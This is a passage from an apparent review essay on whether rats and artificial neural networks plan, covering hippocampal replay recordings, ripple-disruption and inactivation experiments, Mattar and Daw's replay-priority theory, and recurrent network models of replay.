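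None of the hippocampal recordings meets these conditions, partly because of the tasks. In the W-shaped maze, the correct arm depended on which arm the rat had visited last, so the rat needed only to remember its last visit. The prefrontal signal that predicts the rat's choice could equally be a memory of which arm is correct, such as "left this time", rather than a measure of each arm's value.

Van der Meer and Redish (2009), in *Covert expectation of reward in rat ventral striatum at decision points*, recorded from the ventral striatum, a region that Daw and colleagues also scanned in people making two-step choices. Cells that responded when a rat received food also became active at the junction, where there was no food, and just before the rat turned back from a mistake. The effect disappeared as the behaviour became automatic. A rat would show this pattern if it considered rewards while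 deliberating and stopped once it had formed a habit.

In *A functional difference in information processing between orbitofrontal cortex and ventral striatum during decision-making behaviour*, Stott and Redish (2014) gave rats a choice between rewards that differed in size and delay. The ventral striatum carried information about reward before the rats decided, while the orbitofrontal cortex, another region associated with value, did so only afterwards. Signals in the ventral striatum therefore come early enough to influence the choice, but those in the orbitofrontal cortex may serve to check the outcome.

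Even so, a burst of reward-related activity at a junction could mean only that the rat expects food soon, whichever way it turns. To show that the activity reflects the value of a particular route, researchers would have to record from the hippocampus and the ventral striatum at the same time and check whether the reward signal changes as the decoded position moves from one arm to the other. The two regions may be coordinated closely enough for this to work. Drieu and Zugaro cite evidence that cells in the ventral striatum, like place cells, shift their firing relative to the theta rhythm as the animal moves.

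The rat might also evaluate routes before it reaches the junction. Pfeiffer and Foster speculate that replay could strengthen links between the places along a route and estimates of their value, which the rat would use later as it reached each place. The rat would then only compare stored values at the junction, like the agent that replays experience during a pause. A recording made only at the junction could miss the evaluation.

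## Causal tests in brains and network models of replay

Recordings alone cannot show that a rat uses the routes its hippocampus represents. Some researchers have therefore interrupted this activity and measured how that affects the rat's choices. Others have built networks that produce similar sequences of activity, to find out what the sequences could be for and what a network needs to produce them.

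### Interrupting ripples

Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012), in *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, disrupted sharp-wave ripples, the bursts in which most replay occurs, in rats on the W-shaped maze that Tang and colleagues later used. They scored outbound runs, on which the rat must choose the side arm it did not visit last, separately from inbound runs back to the centre.

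In six rats, a computer sent an electrical pulse to fibres that lead into the recorded part of the hippocampus whenever electrodes detected a ripple. The pulse ended the ripple within 25 milliseconds of its start and suppressed firing for about a tenth of a second. Four control rats received the pulse 150 to 200 milliseconds later, which left the ripple intact, and four others had no implant.

Over eight days, the rats with interrupted ripples did worse on outbound runs, and all six learned more slowly than all eight controls. There are 3,003 ways to pick six rats out of 14, so the probability of a complete split in either direction by chance is below 0.0007. The rats with interrupted ripples made normal inbound runs. Their place fields were as stable as those of the controls, so the pulses had not damaged the map of the maze.

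Awake ripples therefore help rats make outbound choices, but not necessarily by letting them compare routes. The rat also has to remember which arm it visited last, and a rat that had forgotten would make the same mistakes as one that could not plan. Jadhav and colleagues describe the deficit as one of spatial working memory. The ripples seem to matter for using the rule as well as learning it, because three control rats got worse when the team began interrupting their ripples on day 9.

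Ripples also affect memory when there is no choice to make. In *Selective suppression of hippocampal ripples impairs spatial memory* (2009), researchers suppressed ripples after training, and the rats then did worse on a spatial memory task. But the effect depends on the task. Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024), in *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, found no such deficit when rats repeatedly had to learn new locations.

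These experiments also trigger a pulse on any ripple, regardless of what the cells represent during it. The review *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* therefore says that interrupting ripples "presumably" interrupts replay.

### Inactivating the hippocampus

In 2017, Miller, Botvinick and Brody tested planning more directly with a rat version of the two-step task, which distinguishes planning from reliance on cached values by what an animal does after a rare transition. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (2022) describes the procedure. The rat pokes its nose into one of two ports. One choice makes the left outcome port available 80 per cent of the time and the right one 20 per cent, and the other reverses these odds. One outcome port gives water on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 20 per cent, and these chances swap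 without warning.

Researchers silenced brain regions in rats with muscimol, a drug that temporarily stops neurons from firing, and fitted computational models to the rats' choices. *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* reports that silencing either the dorsal (upper) hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex reduced the rats' use of model-based learning. The hippocampal result contrasts with several earlier tests, in which animals with hippocampal damage still planned successfully.

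The task closely resembles the simplified version in which Akam and colleagues showed that a habit can imitate planning. The rats could have learned such a habit, because they had a lot of training and the link between choices and outcome ports stayed the same for each rat. If they did, silencing the hippocampus might have disrupted their record of which outcome port was currently better rather than a simulation of the future.

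In the 2022 paper on value representations, Miller and colleagues later used light to disturb neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex at chosen moments. They concluded that the region's value signals do not directly drive the choice, but supply information about expected reward to a learning process elsewhere in the brain, which then changes later choices. The paper's reviewers cautioned that the region might still be necessary for choosing in other settings. The muscimol result leaves open whether the hippocampus contributes to choosing, to learning, or to both, because the drug was present for the whole session, both when the rats chose and when they learned from the outcome.

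Meyer-Mueller, Jacob and colleagues, in *Dorsal, but not ventral, hippocampal inactivation alters deliberation in rats*, used muscimol to silence parts of the hippocampus and studied the effect on vicarious trial and error, in which a rat looks back and forth at a junction. Silencing the dorsal hippocampus subtly changed this behaviour, but silencing the ventral (lower) part did not. This links the dorsal hippocampus to the behaviour, which is only weak evidence of planning.

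### Silencing a region or changing a route

The hippocampus represents where the rat is, where it has been and where it might go. Suppose silencing the hippocampus makes a rat in the small maze choose the right-hand corridor on 60 per cent of runs instead of 90. The extra mistakes could mean that the rat can no longer simulate the corridors, has forgotten which one holds the 10, or has become unsure of where it is.

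Changing a single represented route allows a more specific prediction. When researchers edited the route represented in a Sokoban agent, the agent took the long way round and still solved the level, which a merely confused agent would not have done.

A closer equivalent in rats would be to decode each sequence as it begins and interrupt only those that represent one particular arm. If interrupting left-arm sequences reduced left turns and interrupting right-arm sequences reduced right turns, a general loss of memory or attention could not explain both results. This would still only remove a represented route, without replacing it with another. To test whether the rat evaluates routes, researchers would also have to change the represented outcome of one route, such as its reward, and check whether the rat's preference changed to match.

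### Gain times need

A theory of which places the brain should replay, and when, makes it easier to interpret such experiments. Mattar and Daw (2018), in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*, propose that each replayed step updates the stored value of an action, and that the brain replays the most useful steps first. The usefulness of a step is the extra reward the agent can expect from the update:

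Priority(s, a) = Gain(s, a) × Need(s)

Gain(s, a) = Σ [π_new(a′ | s) − π_old(a′ | s)] · Q_new(s, a′), summed over the actions a′

Here π_old and π_new are the probabilities of choosing each action before and after the update, and Q_new contains the updated action values. Gain measures how much better the agent would choose in state *s* after the update. Need is the discounted number of times the agent expects to visit *s*, which is the corresponding entry in its successor representation.

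Suppose an agent in the small maze is one step from the junction, where its stored values are 5.4 for left and 9 for right. It always chooses the larger value. It has just learned at the left halfway square that the reward there is now 20. Replaying "turn left, reach the halfway square" would raise the value of turning left to 0.9 × 20 = 18. The table compares this step with two others, assuming that each replay updates the stored value completely.

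| Step to replay | Gain | Need | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, if the reward is now 20 | 18 − 9 = 9 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Left turn, if the reward is now only 8 | 0, because 7.2 is still less than 9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A turn three steps away that the agent reaches one time in ten | 20 | 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.073 | 1.5 |

The agent should replay the left turn first if the reward is 20, even though the distant turn has a larger gain. If the reward is only 8, replaying the left turn has no value because the agent would still go right.

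Mattar and Daw explain that the theory balances the need to evaluate imminent choices against the gain from carrying new information back to earlier places. When a rat finds an unexpected reward, updating the last step makes the step before it worth updating, which produces a backward sequence. Before a run, need is high for the places just ahead, which favours forward sequences. The same theory can cover both planning just before a choice and updating stored values during an earlier rest.

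Calculating gain exactly requires knowing what an update would change before making it, and the brain may not need to do this. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* describes a simpler mechanism that uses past experience and the layout of the environment to choose what to replay. It often produces the sequences the theory predicts, especially early in learning, and it learns almost as well. A match between recorded replay and the predicted order therefore doesn't prove that the brain calculates gain and need.

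The original theory also assumes that the agent knows its environment. *Exploring replay* (Antonov and Dayan, 2025) extends it to agents that are uncertain. In the paper's example, one option is rewarded 51 per cent of the time, and the agent estimates 50 per cent for the other but is very uncertain. The original theory favours replaying the first option, whereas the extended theory favours the second because trying it could reveal that it is better. A rat that replays a route that looks slightly worse might therefore be planning to explore rather than failing to plan.

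### A network that can stop to think

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, built a network that learns when to plan instead of calculating each plan's benefit beforehand. In the task, the player had 20 seconds to find a hidden goal in a four-by-four maze and then return to it as often as possible, each time from a new random square. The walls and goal changed after each 20-second episode, and leaving the maze on one side meant entering on the opposite side.

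The network had 100 recurrent units. At each step, it could either move, which took 400 milliseconds of simulated time, or imagine a path, which took 120. To imagine a path, it sampled an action from its policy (its probabilities of choosing each action) and predicted the next square. It repeated this until it predicted that it had reached the goal, up to a maximum of eight actions. It then received the imagined actions and a signal for whether they had reached the goal, and continued from its real position.

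Imagining a path gave the network no new facts about the maze and used up time it could have spent moving. On these figures, an imagined path is worthwhile only if it saves more than 120/400, or 0.3, of a move on average. The researchers built in the ability to imagine paths, but the network had to learn when to do it and how to use the results. It trained on eight million episodes, a small share of the roughly 270 million possible combinations of maze and goal. Its weights then stayed fixed, so it had to adapt to each new maze through its activations.

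After training, about 30 per cent of the network's steps were imagined paths. It generated more of them when it was far from the goal and at the start of each return journey. Blocking them lowered its score, and so did moving the same number to random times, so the network had learned when imagined paths were useful.

Jensen and colleagues then made the network imagine a fixed number of paths before returning to the goal. The more paths it imagined, up to at least 15 paths, the fewer moves it needed. When they withheld the results of the imagined paths but let the network run for the same number of steps, the improvement was much smaller. The Sokoban pauses had no equivalent control, so that experiment could not separate the effect of extra processing from that of considering particular routes.

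The clearest evidence of evaluation came from comparing the effects of two imagined paths from the same maze, position and internal state. The network became more likely to take a path's first step if the path reached the goal, and less likely if it failed. The network thus forms a sequence of possible actions, evaluates it by its predicted result and changes its choice, which meets all three of Bush and colleagues' conditions.

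Each imagined path is a sample from the network's forecast of its own behaviour, much like the habit forecast at the junction. The path becomes part of a plan because the network checks where it leads and adjusts its policy. It is less clear whether the network also searches, as Taufeeque and colleagues define it. Jensen and colleagues expect each path to gradually improve a single policy, but they did not test whether the network can remember several paths and choose between them.

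The network also relied less on imagined paths as training continued, and smaller networks often used them more than larger ones. This suggests that planning stands in for good responses that a network has not yet learned or lacks the capacity to store. The same network could therefore plan in a situation early in training and respond from its cached policy later.

### Matching people and rats

Jensen and colleagues also gave the maze task to 94 people online. They estimated thinking time by subtracting the time needed to see the maze and press a key from each person's response time. They measured this baseline in separate episodes that showed the best route. Like the network, people thought for longer when the goal was far away and before the first move of a journey.

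The match is weaker for individual pauses. When the researchers made the network follow each person's moves, its probability of imagining a path correlated at 0.186 with that person's thinking time. Distance to the goal alone correlated at 0.272. After the researchers accounted for distance, the network's correlation fell to 0.070, which corresponds to about half a per cent of the variation in thinking time. The network explains why it makes sense to think longer in some situations, but this correlation is too small to show that people imagine paths the way the network does.

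The team reanalysed Widloski and Foster's recordings of rats in mazes with movable barriers, which covered 37 sessions with 187 to 333 cells each. Replay avoided walls and reached the home well at rates above chance. The rat's next step was more likely to match the first step of a replayed path if that path reached the home well without crossing a wall. This difference was not significant on trips to an unknown location, when the rat could not have known which paths would succeed.

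This would be expected if rats evaluated replayed paths, but a rat that already intended to take a good route might also replay that route. The researchers could measure the network's policy before and after each path, but in rats they had to test indirectly, by checking whether replay got better while the rat stood still. The third replay in a series favoured the home well more strongly than the first (p = 0.009), while the evidence that the second did so was weaker (p = 0.068).

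Rats might also stop replaying once they have found a successful path. The longer series would then be mostly those with poor starts, which could create an apparent improvement. Jensen and colleagues ruled this out in the network by sampling a second, unused path from its policy each time, which is impossible in rats. They think the problem is less likely in rats because the delay of 5 to 15 seconds before the next reward gave them time to keep replaying after finding a successful path. That delay may also explain why the rats, unlike people, did not pause longer when they were further from the goal.

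### Replay without a planning objective

Networks can produce similar sequences without being trained to reach goals or choose routes. In *Sufficient Conditions for Offline Reactivation in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Krishna, Bredenberg and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to track a simulated animal's position from its movements. The networks' activity was noisy, so they also had to learn to correct the resulting errors.

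When the researchers removed the input, the networks kept moving through patterns of activity they had used while tracking. The theory describes each small change as

Δr = σ² ∇log p(r) Δt + √2 · σ · η

Here *r* is the network's activity, p(r) is how common that pattern was during tracking, and η is random noise of strength σ. The first term, which the network learned to correct noise, pushes activity towards more common patterns, and the second pushes it in a random direction. The factor √2 comes from doubling the variance of the noise at rest, although the networks showed similar activity without the doubling.

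A network that had only tracked movement through the small maze would never have encountered positions inside the walls. If noise pushed its activity towards a wall, the correction would push it back, but it would correct a push along a corridor less strongly. The decoded position could therefore wander down the left corridor sometimes and the right corridor at other times, even if the network contained no information about the rewards.

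The activity also reflected where the animal had spent its time. When Krishna and colleagues trained networks on paths that kept to a ring in the middle of the arena, the activity at rest favoured the ring. A tendency to replay a frequently visited goal could arise in the same way. Their mathematical analysis predicts how often each pattern returns but not the order in which the patterns occur.

Unlike real replay, these random walks tend to get stuck and are no faster than the original movement. *Second-Order Dynamics in Noisy RNNs Produce Exploration and Temporal Compression in Replay* (Casco-Rodriguez, Krishna and Baraniuk, 2026) added two mechanisms to trained networks to correct this. Adaptation reduces activity that has lasted for some time, which helps the network leave a position where it would otherwise stay. Momentum keeps activity moving in its recent direction.

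On a T-shaped maze and a triangular track, adaptation could make a single sequence visit several endpoints, though each training path had gone to only one. Momentum usually increased this exploration and shortened the time a sequence took to reach its endpoint by up to 30 per cent, making it at most about 1.4 times as fast as the original movement. Many estimates for animals range from 8 to 20 times, so the networks do not fully reproduce the speed of replay. But they show that a sequence can visit both arms of a maze, or combine paths in a new way, without any process that evaluates them.

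Replay-like sequences are therefore not sufficient evidence of planning. Krishna and colleagues point out that the brain could still use them for other computations. A brain could evaluate spontaneous sequences much as Jensen's network evaluates samples from its policy. Evidence of planning has to show that a sequence affects the choice, and that the effect depends on where the sequence leads.

Some findings in rats are harder to explain as noise around a learned map. Krishna's networks learned from many paths in an unchanging environment, whereas replay in Widloski and Foster's rats soon adapted to new barriers. The noise account also does not explain why rats follow successful replays more often than unsuccessful ones. But an existing intention could produce that link, so these findings favour planning but do not establish it.

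A plan could also form outside the hippocampus and appear there afterwards. *REMI* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that plans with simulated grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations and, in animals, lie in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Place cells help the network recall the goal, a separate planning network moves the grid-cell activity towards that goal, and the place cells then reconstruct what the animal would sense along the way. Although the place-cell sequence does not produce the plan, silencing the place cells would still impair planning, because the network uses them to recall the goal.

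### Brains and artificial networks compared

The difference between Jensen's results in networks and in rats comes largely from what the researchers could measure and change.

| | Rats | Artificial networks |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Usually tens to hundreds of cells at a time | Every activation and weight |
| Intervention | Mostly a region, a group of neurons or a whole ripple | A chosen representation, at a chosen place and step |
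| Repeating a choice | Similar runs, but never the same brain state | Exactly the same internal state, as often as needed |
| Order of processing | Successive moments | Layers in one pass, or repeated steps in a recurrent network |

Failure to decode a route is easier to interpret in an artificial network than in a brain, but it is still not conclusive. If a decoder finds no left-hand route in a rat, the route may be encoded in cells that the electrodes missed. In an artificial network, researchers can examine every unit, but the route may still be in a form their decoder cannot read. Access to the weights also lets them trace how the representation of one route suppresses that of another, as in Sokoban, instead of inferring this from activity.

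In both brains and artificial networks, representing a route is different from using it, and a successful intervention shows only that whatever the researchers changed has a causal role. Silencing a rat's hippocampus is most like ablating a large part of a network, which can reduce performance for many reasons. It should therefore carry less weight as evidence than steering a network towards a particular route.

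Similar behaviour or activity is not enough to conclude that two systems use the same mechanism. Jensen's network and a rat can both produce sequences towards a goal, but we have direct evidence that the result of a sequence changes the next choice only for the network. Similarly, finding a planning algorithm in a Sokoban network's weights does not make it more likely that rats use that algorithm, because training and evolution may have produced different solutions.

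Timing is also hard to compare between rats and networks. In a rat, activity for the left arm can come 125 milliseconds before activity for the right, so researchers can look for alternation and test whether it precedes the choice. A transformer can process both routes in the same layer, so a lack of alternation isn't evidence that it failed to compare them. The steps of a recurrent network, or the successive tokens a language model writes, are closer to moments in a rat's deliberation because the result of one step can affect what the system considers next.
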